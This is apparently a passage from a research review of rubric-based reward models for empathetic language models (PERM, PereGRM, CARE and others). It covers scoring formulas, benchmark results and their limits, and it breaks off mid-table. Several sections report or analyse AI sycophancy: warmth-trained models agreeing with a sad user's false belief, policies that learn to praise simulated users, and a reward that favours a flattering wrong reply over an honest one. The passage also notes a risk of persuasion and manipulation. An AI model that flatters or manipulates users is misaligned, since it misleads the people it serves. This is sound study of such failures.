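On the team's own empathy benchmark, Gemini preferred Echo-N1's reply to the original Qwen3-32B's 79.9% of the time and to Kimi-K2's 38.0% of the time. In 30 simulated conversations with difficult users, also scored by Gemini, Echo-N1 succeeded in 14 and the original model in none. Gemini had also written the reference replies and much of the training data for Echo-N1's reward model, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's preferences. On a private test of basic skills such as remembering earlier messages, the model's score dropped from 45.5 to 34.6, which the team attributes to the imitation stage before reinforcement learning.

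Zhang and colleagues compared their judge with prompted models and a scalar model. None of these comparisons tests an inferred profile against a fixed empathy rubric, so they don't show how much the profile contributed.

HER-RM, a reward model for role-play, also rewards a policy when its reply beats another. In *HER*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model analyze 300,000 simulated preference pairs, then worked with experts to reduce its 36,373 suggestions to a library of 51 principles. A stronger model used this library to produce training examples. HER-RM learned from these examples to write principles for each dialogue, compare two replies on each principle and name a winner. Its training followed the same two stages as that of DeepSeek's reward model. The policy earns 1 for beating a reply from a frozen earlier version of itself, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The trained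 policy improved on Qwen3-32B by 30% on a role-play benchmark, but that figure includes the benefit of new imitation data.

### PERM: fixed criteria and a harmonic mean

In January 2026, *PERM* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2026) argued that earlier rewards measured empathy from only one side. Scoring only the reply encourages stock phrases, while considering only the user's needs encourages useful but cold advice. Its rubric follows the Empathy Cycle, the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard's 1981 theory, in which empathy is complete only when the other person feels understood.

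The policy first writes an analysis of the user's situation and then a reply. A language model scores them on three dimensions, each with a fixed description of what earns 1 to 5 points:

- Resonation asks whether the analysis correctly identifies the user's feelings, their cause and the need behind them.
- Expression asks whether the reply sounds natural and suits the user's state.
- Reception asks how the user would probably feel on reading the reply.

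In one of the paper's examples, Emily, a stay-at-home mother, writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful. The untrained model replies that this is wonderful and asks about her plans. PERM's policy calls the moment "bittersweet" and acknowledges the work that makes such quiet rare. The second reply should score higher on resonation if Emily is tired, but if she is simply enjoying the quiet, it attributes a sadness to her that she doesn't feel.

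PERM uses the same criteria for everyone, but its judge also reads a short description of the user and their situation. Under the expression rubric, the tone should be "soft for fragile users, grounded for cynical ones". The fixed rubric doesn't specify what suits Emily in particular.

#### Combining the three scores

The scores are rescaled to between 0 and 1 and combined by their harmonic mean:

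empathy = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception)

The lowest score has the most influence on the harmonic mean. In these invented cases, the first reply shows good understanding and is well written, but it would not move the user.

| Resonation | Expression | Reception | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
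| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The plain average gives the first and last replies the same score. It also rewards raising resonation from 0.8 to 1.0 as much as raising reception from 0.2 to 0.4. Under the harmonic mean, the first change adds 0.01 to the reward and the second adds 0.20, so a policy gains far more by improving its worst dimension than by improving its best. As any score approaches zero, so does the reward. EmpRL's product of three probabilities has a similar effect but is harsher, and would give the first reply 0.13.

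The same property makes the reward sensitive to mistakes in the lowest score. If the first reply deserved 0.4 for reception but the judge gave it 0.2, the harmonic mean would fall by 0.20 and the plain average by only 0.07.

A fourth judge, which the paper calls the bystander, rates the reply's general quality and is told to give no credit for emotional expression alone. PERM uses this rating only as a penalty:

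reward = empathy + 0.5 × (quality − 1)

A perfect quality score of 1 leaves the reward unchanged. If the first reply in the table has a quality score of 0.7, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and the reward falls from 0.40 to 0.25. Training also penalized very long outputs.

#### Results with fixed criteria

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 3,000 prompts from EmpatheticDialogues, a public collection of emotional conversations, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Training took under six hours on four GPUs, and the calls to the judge cost less than $30. The team then tested the trained model on EQ-Bench3, where a language model scores responses to difficult social situations from 0 to 100.

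| Training | EQ-Bench3 score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.1 |
| PARTNER's reward | 59.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, a general scalar reward model | 62.3 |
| PERM without resonation | 62.3 |
| PERM without reception | 65.6 |
| PERM without expression | 66.2 |
| PERM | 66.6 |

Resonation accounts for most of the gain. Expression adds only 0.4 points, perhaps because Qwen2.5 already wrote fluent, friendly replies and its more common problem was misreading what the user needed. These comparisons remove whole dimensions, so they don't show whether the harmonic mean works better than a plain average. PERM also raised the score of a stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, but by less, from 83.1 to 85.7.

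In a blind study, 68 people compared pairs of replies. On EQ-Bench3 situations, they found PERM's reply more empathetic than the untrained model's 68.8% of the time and more empathetic than the Skywork-trained policy's 66.7% of the time. They chose PERM's reply over Skywork's as more likely to resolve the situation 72.2% of the time. On everyday conversations from EmpatheticDialogues, PERM and Skywork tied on empathy at 50.0%. The margin of error on each figure is about ten percentage points. These results suggest that fixed criteria can produce improvements that people notice, at least in hard cases.

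### PereGRM: criteria for one user

PERM's judge has little information about a user beyond their age, gender and occupation. In June 2026 several of the same researchers presented PereGRM in *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). PereGRM keeps PERM's three dimensions and writes criteria under each one for the individual user. The paper also introduces PersonaEmp, a dataset built for the task.

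#### The users in PersonaEmp

PersonaEmp draws on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. For each of 2,780 users, it contains a few memories, which are facts or events from earlier conversations, and a persona that a language model inferred from them. The language model then wrote 5,463 messages that these users might send to ask for emotional support, help with a delicate situation between people, or advice on what to say.

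One user is shy, close to a few friends and "not an active person". In one message, two of those friends want to plan something active for the weekend, and the user worries about slowing them down. A general rubric might reward a reply that cheerfully encourages the user to join in. Criteria written for this user might instead reward a reply that recognizes the fear of letting friends down and doesn't treat a dislike of sport as a fault to overcome.

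Three annotators checked 30 examples and judged that the memories supported 94% of the personas and that 91% of the messages called for empathy. The users' histories are real, but their messages are simulated.

#### From memories to a reward

For each dimension, PereGRM first writes criteria and then scores the reply:

criteria = R(message, memories, persona, situation)

score = R(reply, message, memories, persona, situation, criteria)

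R is the same language model in both lines, with different instructions for resonation, expression and reception. PereGRM then combines the three scores with PERM's harmonic mean and subtracts the same quality penalty. It borrows the practice of writing criteria before scoring from DeepSeek's Self-Principled Critique Tuning, but does not use that method's training. Its judge is a prompted general-purpose model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct.

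In the first formula, the criteria don't depend on the reply. But with the published prompt, the judge sees the reply and writes the criteria and score in one output. The judge can therefore score replies in the same GRPO group against slightly different criteria, the problem Hu and colleagues found with criteria written separately for each answer.

Averaging over several sets of criteria reduces this problem. PereGRM can repeat the process K times and average the scores within each dimension:

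final score = (score₁ + score₂ + … + scoreₖ) / K

Suppose a reply scores 0.8 on both resonation and expression, and 0.2 and 0.8 under two sets of reception criteria. PereGRM first averages the reception scores to 0.5, then takes the harmonic mean of the three dimensions, which is 0.67. Taking the harmonic mean for each set first and then averaging would give 0.60. Averaging first limits how much one harsh or badly chosen set of criteria can lower the final score, which matters more with a harmonic mean than with an arithmetic mean.

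PereGRM's drawback is the number of judge calls it makes, which is 3 × K × G per prompt for a group of G replies. For eight replies, that is 192 calls at K = 8, compared with 24 at K = 1.

#### Testing on unfamiliar personalities

To test whether the policy had learned to adapt or only knew familiar kinds of people, the team labeled each user low, medium or high on the Big Five personality traits, such as openness and extraversion. They then grouped similar users and kept one group out of training, which left 2,536 users for training and 244 for testing. A second split assigned users to training and testing at random.

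They trained Qwen3-8B with several rewards, including those from PERM and RLPA. RLPA, a 2025 method, rewards replies for matching a user's preferences and doesn't use a specific theory of empathy. Two language models scored the results from 1 to 5 on each of the three dimensions, and the scores were averaged across dimensions.

| Training | Qwen judge, random split | Qwen judge, held-out personalities | DeepSeek judge, random split | DeepSeek judge, held-out personalities |
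|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.73 | 3.64 | 2.86 | 2.82 |
| PERM | 4.24 | 4.04 | 3.11 | 3.22 |
| RLPA | 4.41 | 4.19 | 3.43 | 3.28 |
| PereGRM, K = 1 | 4.38 | 4.34 | 3.50 | 3.32 |
| PereGRM, K = 8 | 4.53 | 4.44 | 3.58 | 3.38 |

On held-out personalities, PereGRM with K = 8 raised the score from 3.64 to 4.44 (about 22%) with Qwen as the judge and from 2.82 to 3.38 (about 20%) with DeepSeek. On the random split, RLPA scored slightly higher than PereGRM with K = 1 under the Qwen judge, 4.41 against 4.38. But RLPA's score fell more than PereGRM's on held-out personalities, which suggests that PereGRM's policy relies less on having seen similar users.

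The Qwen judge also supplied the reward during training, so the policy may have learned to produce what that particular model scores highly. The differences between the methods were smaller with DeepSeek-v4-flash, which was not used for the reward. PereGRM's lead over PERM on held-out personalities was 0.40 points with the Qwen judge and 0.16 with DeepSeek. Its lead over RLPA was 0.25 with Qwen and 0.10 with DeepSeek.

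The test also favors PereGRM, whose policy was trained on generated criteria for resonation, expression and reception. Both judges scored replies on those same three dimensions, using detailed criteria that DeepSeek had written in advance for each message. On EQ-Bench3, which Zheng and colleagues didn't design, PERM and PereGRM with K = 1 both scored 82.7, and PereGRM with K = 8 scored 83.3.

#### What the user information adds

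The team removed one kind of information at a time from the reward model and retrained the policy. The scores come from the Qwen judge on held-out personalities, with K = 1.

| Information available to PereGRM | Score |
|---|---|
| Memories, persona and situation | 4.34 |
| No persona | 4.07 |
| No situation | 4.03 |
| No memories | 4.02 |

Removing any one of them lowered the score to about the level of PERM, at 4.04. This is surprising because the persona was inferred from the memories and should already capture much of their content. The result suggests that the usefulness of generated criteria is limited by the information used to generate them.

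Another experiment changed which memories the trained policy could read when it wrote a reply. It scored 4.34 with the right user's memories and 4.20 with none, still 0.56 points above the untrained model with memories. So most of the improvement on this test doesn't require knowing the user, and may come from better empathetic replies in general. With another user's memories, the score fell to 3.47, below the untrained model, which shows that the policy does use the memories and that the wrong ones lower its score.

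Zheng and colleagues also compared generated criteria with fixed criteria that people had designed. They report that PereGRM's scores rose consistently with K and exceeded those from the fixed criteria. This is their most direct evidence for writing criteria per user, but it comes from the Qwen judge and from a test that has its own generated criteria. Raising K from 1 to 8 took eight times as many calls and raised the score on held-out personalities by only 0.10 points.

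#### Do people agree with the scores?

Three trained annotators read the memories, personas and messages for 30 cases and rated the replies on the same dimensions. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.38 with Qwen's and 0.49 with DeepSeek's. The correlation among the annotators' own ratings was only 0.12.

The paper takes the first two figures as support for its judges, but human ratings are a weak standard when people who read the same file hardly agree about which reply suits the user. Echo-N1's team predicted such low agreement among outsiders who rate replies meant for someone else. Asking the users themselves would be a better check, but that isn't possible with synthetic messages. Thirty cases are also too few to measure these correlations precisely.

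PersonaEmp contains only single messages, each with one reply. Support usually takes several turns, in which a user can reject advice or reveal what is really wrong, but PereGRM never has to write criteria that account for these developments. Work from September 2026 changes the weights on empathy dimensions from turn to turn.

### Can training for warmth make a model less reliable?

All of these rewards make replies more caring, according to their judges. Other researchers have studied what else changes. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, had a language model rewrite the replies in 1,617 real chatbot conversations to be warmer while keeping their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewrites, then asked the models factual and medical questions.

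The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects this, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. This tendency to agree with users or flatter them is called sycophancy.

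To check whether any additional training would do the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations with cold, concise replies. Those models' error rates changed by between +3 and −13 points, so they mostly stayed about as accurate or improved. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) added GPT-4o to this control in a later version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*, and got similar results. They acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

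#### A challenge from a neutral control

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argued in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the loss of accuracy blamed on warmth was a side effect of the training data. They rebuilt the experiment with 15,870 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats with ChatGPT, and added a neutral control that kept the original replies. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 74% to 65% after either neutral or warm training. Across three models, the neutral version often lost at least as much accuracy as the warm one.

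The neutral control is a fairer baseline than the cold one, since concise and direct replies might themselves help accuracy. But comparing against it doesn't rule out some harm from warmth. Shi and colleagues also built a smaller training set closer to the tasks in their tests. One version used a warm tone throughout, while the other was direct for mathematics, firm for false beliefs, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. The table shows how often each model remained honest under pressure on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs.

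| Model | Before training (%) | Warm everywhere (%) | Tone chosen by task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50 | 27 | 42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31 | 22 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68 | 55 | 62 |

All three models became less honest when every reply was warm, and each did better when the tone was chosen by task. With the ShareGPT data, though, the warm models were more honest on MASK than the neutral ones, and the test has only 125 questions. The evidence fits a narrower version of the objection, that making every reply warm can reduce reliability, by an amount that depends heavily on the data.

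A trade-off may also be avoidable. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a training method that made models safer and their replies warmer. That result concerns refusing harmful requests, not correcting a sad user's mistake.

#### How far PERM's quality penalty helps

These studies mostly trained models to imitate replies, so they don't directly show what an empathy reward does. PERM's experiments provide some evidence. Without the quality penalty, the policy's warmth on EQ-Bench3 rose from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20, but its overall score fell from 66.6 to 64.9. Wang and colleagues describe replies that became ingratiating and stopped addressing the user's problem, so the penalty guards against one kind of flattery.

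It protects accuracy less well, because accuracy is only one of the quality score's five parts, each worth 20 points. Suppose a sad user asks the policy to confirm a false belief. An honest reply gets 0.8 for resonation, 0.8 for expression and 0.4 for reception, because the user won't enjoy reading it. With perfect quality, its reward is 0.60. A reply that agrees with the user gets 0.8 on all three dimensions. Even with no points for accuracy, its quality score is 0.8 and its penalty is only 0.10, so its reward is 0.70 and training would favor it over the honest reply.

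The harmonic mean makes this worse because the honest reply's one low score sharply lowers its total. Raising the penalty weight from 0.5 to 1.0 would give both replies a score of 0.60. Wang and colleagues tried that weight and lost only 0.2 points on EQ-Bench3, but they found that a strong penalty made the policy more cautious and slowed its progress on empathy. Giving no reward to a reply with a serious factual error would be more reliable than either weight. However, the judge would have to recognize the error, and PERM's judge has no reference answer to check against.

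PERM's evaluation covered emotional intelligence, daily conversation and people's preferences, but not whether the policy corrects false beliefs. PereGRM uses the same penalty, and its tailored criteria could encourage or discourage such corrections. With enough information about a user, the generator could write "corrects the mistake without making them feel foolish". But the instructions for reception are to judge whether the reply makes this user "genuinely eager to continue the conversation", and a criterion written to satisfy that may reward telling them what they want to hear.

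## September 2026: criteria that change at each turn of a conversation

PereGRM writes criteria for a particular user, but it scores only one reply to one message. Suppose the user who failed the exam mentions a few messages later that they freeze when the clock starts, and then asks how to prepare for the resit in March. The listening reply suits the first message but would irritate them as an answer to the last. In September 2026, Huang and colleagues, mostly at the University of Science and Technology of China and the AI company SenseTime, presented CARE (context-adaptive rubric evolution), a reward model that writes a new rubric at every turn.

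### Fixed dimensions, changing weights and criteria

CARE keeps the same three dimensions throughout a conversation:

- Cognitive empathy means understanding the user's situation and, where it helps, offering a clearer way to see it.
- Affective empathy means recognizing the user's feelings and helping them feel accepted.
- Proactive empathy means helping the user become able to act, which takes more than advice or general encouragement.

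The rubric generator, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, reads only the dialogue up to the user's latest message. For each of three dimensions, it writes a one-sentence reason, a weight, and then several criteria that describe what earns each score from 0 to 5. The weights add up to 1. Its training rubrics averaged 971 words, while the replies in its preference data averaged about 75.

A separate judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scores the reply on every criterion. The reward is

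reward = w(cognitive) · mean cognitive score + w(affective) · mean affective score + w(proactive) · mean proactive score

Averaging within each dimension stops a dimension from gaining influence just because it has more criteria. Unlike PERM's harmonic mean, the weighted sum lets a high score on one dimension make up for a low score on another.

In one of the paper's cases, a user faces a possible breakup, and the generator sets the weights to 0.40 for cognitive, 0.35 for affective and 0.25 for proactive empathy. In another, a parent blames themselves for their son's withdrawal, and the weights are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. The table applies both sets of weights to two invented replies with invented scores. Each dimension has two criteria, and the scores are divided by 5 before weighting.

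| Reply | Cognitive | Affective | Proactive | Reward, breakup weights | Reward, parent weights | Reward, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the conflict | 5, 4 | 2, 3 | 3, 3 | 0.685 | 0.645 | 0.667 |
| Comforts the user | 2, 3 | 5, 4 | 3, 3 | 0.665 | 0.705 | 0.667 |

With the breakup weights, the first reply scores 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.685. The replies tie under equal weights, and each scores higher under one of the generated sets. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so even these small gaps can have a large effect when all the replies score about the same.

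The policy samples six replies at each turn, and the judge scores all six under the same rubric. This avoids the inconsistency that Hu and colleagues found when a model writes separate criteria for each answer. At the next turn, the generator writes a new rubric.

### Training the generator

#### Imitation

The first stage used 1,500 examples from ESConv and MINT, two collections of emotional-support dialogues that label the strategies in each supporter's reply. A fixed table assigns each strategy to a dimension, so questioning counts as cognitive, validation as affective and advice as proactive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro read the dialogue, the supporter's reply and the labels, then wrote a rubric for that turn. Two other language models checked that the criteria were clear, specific to the turn and not repetitive. They also scored the supporter's reply, and the team discarded the rubric if their overall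 scores differed by more than 0.2 points. The generator learned to write the rubrics that were kept from the dialogue alone.

These rubrics take their weights largely from what the supporter did, which may not be what the user needed. In one training example, a user wants to know what is on an old friend's mind but feels it would be strange to ask directly. The supporter, a chatbot, has been giving advice, and the rubric gives affective empathy the lowest weight, 0.25, because most of the reply is problem-solving. A generator trained on such examples may simply learn the chatbot's habits.

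#### Human preferences

For the second stage, the team selected turns from the middle of conversations between people and chatbots, and had GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 reply to them. Three annotators judged each pair of replies without knowing which models had written them, and the majority choice became the label. This produced 2,800 preference pairs.

The generator then trained by GRPO. It wrote rubrics for each dialogue, the judge scored both replies under each rubric, and the rubric earned

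reward = preference + 0.1 × alignment + 0.3 × format

The preference term measures how well the rubric separates the two replies. For each criterion, the program calculates

tanh( (score of preferred reply − score of other reply) / 0.7 )

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. It averages the results within each dimension and combines the dimensions using the rubric's weights. If the scores stay on the 0-to-5 scale, a one-point lead is worth 0.89 and a two-point lead 0.99. A rubric therefore gains more by favoring the preferred reply on many criteria than by favoring it heavily on one.

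The alignment term scores the order of the weights. It starts at 1 and drops by 0.5 if the dimension with the most strategies in the preferred reply doesn't have the highest weight. It drops by another 0.5 if a dimension with no strategies in that reply outweighs one that has some. The format term is 1 for a rubric in the required format and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a rubric uses the breakup weights and has two criteria per dimension. The preferred reply leads by one point on both cognitive criteria, ties on both affective criteria, and trails by one point on one of the two proactive criteria. The preference term is 0.40 × 0.89 − 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.25. If the preferred reply contains two cognitive strategies, one affective strategy and no proactive strategies, the weights are in an acceptable order, so the alignment term is 1. The total is 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.65.

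After imitation training alone, cognitive empathy had the highest weight at nearly every turn, whatever the user's emotion. After preference training, affective empathy had the highest weight in the early turns, and cognitive empathy overtook it around turn 8. Negative emotions raised the weight of affective empathy, while positive emotions raised that of cognitive empathy. Proactive empathy usually had a low weight.

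### Simulated users in training and testing

Huang and colleagues trained policies with two existing methods, RLVER and MICA, but replaced their rewards with CARE's. In both methods, the policy talks to a simulated user, a language model that plays a person seeking support.

#### RLVER and SentientBench

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced the simulated user in RLVER. This user receives a personality, a background story, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply from the policy, it reasons about how this person would feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the next message. The paper's benchmark, SentientBench, runs 100 such conversations and averages the final emotion scores. A conversation succeeds if the score reaches 100 and fails if it ends below 10.

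The evidence that these scores resemble human feelings is limited. For 100 points in the conversations, four people judged whether the user's mood should rise or fall, and they agreed with the simulation 85.3% of the time on average. Across the tested models, the scores also correlated at 0.82 with ratings on a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess relationships. But DeepSeek-V3, the language model that had played the user, also filled in the questionnaire, based on the simulated user's thoughts.

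*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used the final emotion score as the reward, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on SentientBench from 13.3 to 79.2. The result depended heavily on the simulated user's character. A policy trained with a more reserved and demanding user reached only 66.4, and it also did worse when tested on demanding users.

#### MICA and EMPA

Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *EMPA*, introduced a benchmark that describes a simulated user's unmet needs with three numbers, one for each of the dimensions that CARE later adopted. After each turn, a judge marks progress or setbacks on each dimension. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, turned this into a reward for each turn:

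reward = distance before the reply − distance after it

distance = √( cognitive need² + affective need² + proactive need² )

MICA also gives a reply credit for progress later in the conversation.

Suppose a user has a cognitive need of 3, an affective need of 4 and no proactive need, which gives a distance of 5. A reply that lowers the affective need by 2 earns a reward of 1.39, while one that lowers the cognitive need by 2 earns 0.88. MICA therefore favors reducing whichever need is greatest. Huang and colleagues describe earlier rewards as largely fixed across turns. MICA's formula is fixed, but the need it favors can change from turn to turn. CARE differs more clearly in that it writes new criteria and learns its priorities from human choices.

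EMPA's test set has 30 conversations of up to 45 turns each. In half of the conversations, the user rejects generic comfort. The overall index weights outcome at 40%, efficiency at 20% and stability at 40%, and it can exceed 100. On the benchmark's own leaderboard, Claude 4.6 Opus scored 107.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.7 and GPT-4o 33.7.

The benchmark has some protection against flattery. When Zhang and colleagues replaced 98 replies with platitudes, slogans or psychological jargon, EMPA's measure of progress fell in 81.6% of cases. A language model judging without a rubric scored the replacements higher than the originals on average.

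### Results under three judges

The policies in this comparison all started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Huang and colleagues repeated each test with three judges. On SentientBench, the model that plays the user also produces the emotion score, so changing the judge also changes the conversation partner.

| Benchmark | Judge | Untrained | RLVER | MICA, reproduced | CARE in MICA | CARE in RLVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
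| SentientBench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.14 | 46.53 | 78.98 | 87.40 | 91.41 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.55 | 53.12 | 83.54 | 97.76 | 98.85 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 31.94 | 64.96 | 82.51 | 94.84 | 96.50 |
| EQ-Bench3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 42.53 | 44.23 | 51.47 | 57.53 | 55.88 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.43 | 43.98 | 51.93 | 58.82 | 59.60 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 32.10 | 32.00 | 35.10 | 37.58 | 37.65 |
| EMPA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.38 | 26.05 | 52.10 | 94.84 | 95.77 |
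| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.95 | 14.65 | 28.11 | 81.20 | 83.54 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 22.97 | 19.19 | 25.42 | 36.70 | 38.44 |

The two CARE policies took the top two places in every row. CARE also helped both training methods. The version trained in RLVER's conversations did best on EMPA, whose simulated users were not in its training, so it is less likely that the policy only learned the quirks of one simulation.

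The size of the improvement is much less certain than its direction. CARE leads MICA on EMPA by 55 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, but by 13 with GPT-5.5. Gemini's outcome scores rose from 18.1 to 92.3, while GPT-5.5's rose from 18.8 to 42.3. GPT-5.5's efficiency scores barely rose. The paper gives no evidence about which judge agrees more closely with real users.

On SentientBench, conversations also reached the full 100 points less often with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user than with Gemini. With GPT-5.5, the best CARE policy averaged 96.50 but reached 100 in only 30% of conversations, and MICA did so in 6%. With Gemini, CARE reached 100 in 88% of conversations, which leaves the benchmark little room to measure further improvement.

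The reproduced version of MICA may also make CARE's lead look larger than it is. Zhang and colleagues report that MICA scored 58.2 on EMPA with the same base model and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, about twice the 28.11 in the reproduction. The untrained model scored nearly the same in both papers. CARE's lead over the published MICA score is 25 points. Shorter training conversations could explain part of the difference between the two MICA scores, since Zhang and colleagues trained on up to 15 turns and Huang and colleagues used eight.

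CARE beat MICA by 2.5 to 7.7 points on EQ-Bench3, which also includes tasks that involve analyzing written transcripts. Larger policies gained less. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, CARE raised Qwen3-8B from 61.6 to 68.2 and Qwen3-32B from 73.5 to 76.4.

### Which parts of the rubric matter

Huang and colleagues also trained policies with parts of CARE removed or replaced. They tested them on SentientBench with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the simulated user.

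| Reward during training | Score | Successes (%) | Failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CARE rubric | 91.41 | 72.33 | 2.00 |
| Generated criteria, equal weights | 64.20 | 34.33 | 24.00 |
| Six fixed criteria, generated weights | 41.62 | 1.33 | 41.33 |
| Generator without preference training | 28.21 | 10.67 | 62.00 |
| Scalar reward model | 22.92 | 1.33 | 65.00 |

Replacing the generated criteria with six fixed ones, two for each dimension, lowered the score by 50 points. Making the weights equal lowered it by 27. Both the criteria and the weights seem to matter, the criteria more so.

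The generator trained only by imitation produced a policy 13 points worse than the one from the six fixed criteria, so writing criteria for each turn was not an advantage in itself. That generator nearly always put cognitive empathy first, so it probably rewarded the policy for analyzing people who were still upset. Its policy had more failures but also more complete successes (10.67% against 1.33%). The fixed criteria were used with generated weights. A rubric with fixed weights as well might have done worse, but the team didn't report one.

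The paper calls the variant in the last row a scalar reward model and says that it uses MICA's reward model. MICA itself scored 78.98 on the same test, so the variant's low score must partly reflect how the team combined that reward with a different training method. RLVER's original reward, which uses no rubric, led to a score of 46.53, which is higher than the result with six fixed criteria.

The equal-weights result is surprisingly poor, given that the weights in the paper's three detailed cases all lie between 0.25 and 0.45. It also doesn't show whether the weights have to change from turn to turn. On average, affective empathy had the highest weight until about turn 8, and the training conversations lasted only eight turns. If the team counted turns the same way in both places, the policy trained mostly under rubrics that put affective empathy first. A constant weight of, say, 0.45 for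 affective empathy might have recovered much of the 27 points. Comparing the changing weights with constant ones like this would test the paper's main idea, that priorities should follow the conversation, more directly than comparing them with equal weights.

### Agreement with human choices

The team also tested the rubrics on 166 preference pairs held out of training. The generator wrote a rubric from the dialogue, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash used it to score both replies. The figures are percentages of pairs.

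| Generator's training | Human choice scored higher | Tie | Other reply scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 13.8 | 36.8 |
| Imitation only | 47.6 | 24.1 | 28.3 |
| Preference training only | 53.3 | 18.7 | 28.0 |
| Both, without the alignment reward | 56.4 | 9.7 | 33.9 |
| Both | 59.4 | 11.5 | 29.1 |

The fully trained rubrics favored the human choice 59.4% of the time, or 67% excluding ties. That is only ten points better than an untrained generator. With 166 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so the three-point benefit of the alignment reward could easily be chance.

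The policy can still improve a lot despite such a modest figure. Three strong models wrote the replies in these pairs, so many pairs probably contained two good replies that people would also find hard to rank. A 7-billion-parameter policy makes cruder mistakes, which are easier to detect with a rubric. Training also combines thousands of judgments, so a signal that is right somewhat more often than wrong can still improve the policy.

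Agreement with people doesn't explain the ablation results, though. Excluding ties, the imitation-only rubrics favored the human choice 63% of the time, only four points less than the fully trained ones, yet the resulting policies scored 28.21 and 91.41, respectively. Ties may explain some of this gap, because the imitation-only rubrics gave equal scores to almost a quarter of the pairs, and GRPO learns nothing from replies with equal scores. The simulated users may explain more of it. They are language models, as is the judge that supplied the reward, and a policy trained to write supportive replies that one language model rates highly will probably get high ratings from others. High scores on SentientBench and EMPA may therefore partly reflect preferences that language models share.

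#### The human comparison

The best check on this is a blind comparison by 15 annotators with backgrounds in psychology. Each read 30 conversations from a pool of 50 and chose the best of three possible next replies. Excluding ties, they chose CARE's reply 224 times (51.5%), RLVER's 107 times (24.6%) and MICA's 104 times (23.9%). If the policies had been equally good, each would have been chosen about a third of the time.

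The annotators preferred CARE by a clear margin, but they saw only single replies, which can't show whether support improves over a whole conversation as the criteria change. The conversations also came from the same collection as the generator's preference data, although the team hadn't trained on those conversations. The annotators chose MICA and RLVER about equally often, although MICA had led RLVER by 32 points on SentientBench with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. People reading one reply at a time may miss differences that produce a large gap on that benchmark.

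### General abilities and the risk of persuasion

Training with CARE did little harm to the policies' other skills. Across four base models, scores on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench rose by 5.8 points on average, while scores on the math benchmark MATH-500 stayed about the same. Scores on IFBench, which tests precise instruction following, rose for two models and fell for two, by no more than 2.6 points. The coding gain may come from a side effect of training, such as a change in how the models format their answers, since practice at emotional support has no obvious link to coding.

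These tests don't check whether a policy agrees with sad users' false beliefs, a failure that Ibrahim and colleagues found in models trained to be warm. CARE may carry less of this risk. On EQ-Bench3, all three judges rated its policies one to three points out of 20 lower than MICA's on warmth, though higher overall. But a policy can flatter people without sounding especially warm. In RLVER's experiments, Wang and colleagues found that the policy praised simulated users more often as training went on, and that the praise increasingly improved their mood.

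Huang and colleagues warn that an adaptive reward can make a policy more persuasive as well as more supportive. They recommend monitoring for manipulation, over-reliance and advice beyond the system's competence, and say that the system is no substitute for clinical care. Manipulation is a concrete concern with EMPA, a benchmark they use, because many of its simulated users resist help. Zhang and colleagues count "goal-oriented persuasion" among the skills needed to change such a user's behavior. A policy that scores well has become better at overcoming resistance, including resistance a real person might have good reason for. Over-reliance is harder to test because each simulated user has only one conversation, so neither SentientBench nor EMPA would lower the score of a chatbot whose users came back every night instead of calling a friend.

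## Mid-2025 to late 2026: combining scores and updating criteria during training

CARE changes its rubric as a conversation develops. Other methods change the reward as the policy improves, because a rubric that separates good answers from bad ones early in training may stop doing so later. Some combine the judge's verdicts in a new way, and others rewrite the criteria.

### Two faults of the weighted sum

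Most rubric rewards are weighted sums of the judge's verdicts, divided by the total weight. The table applies this rule to four invented replies to the failed-exam message.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Reply D |
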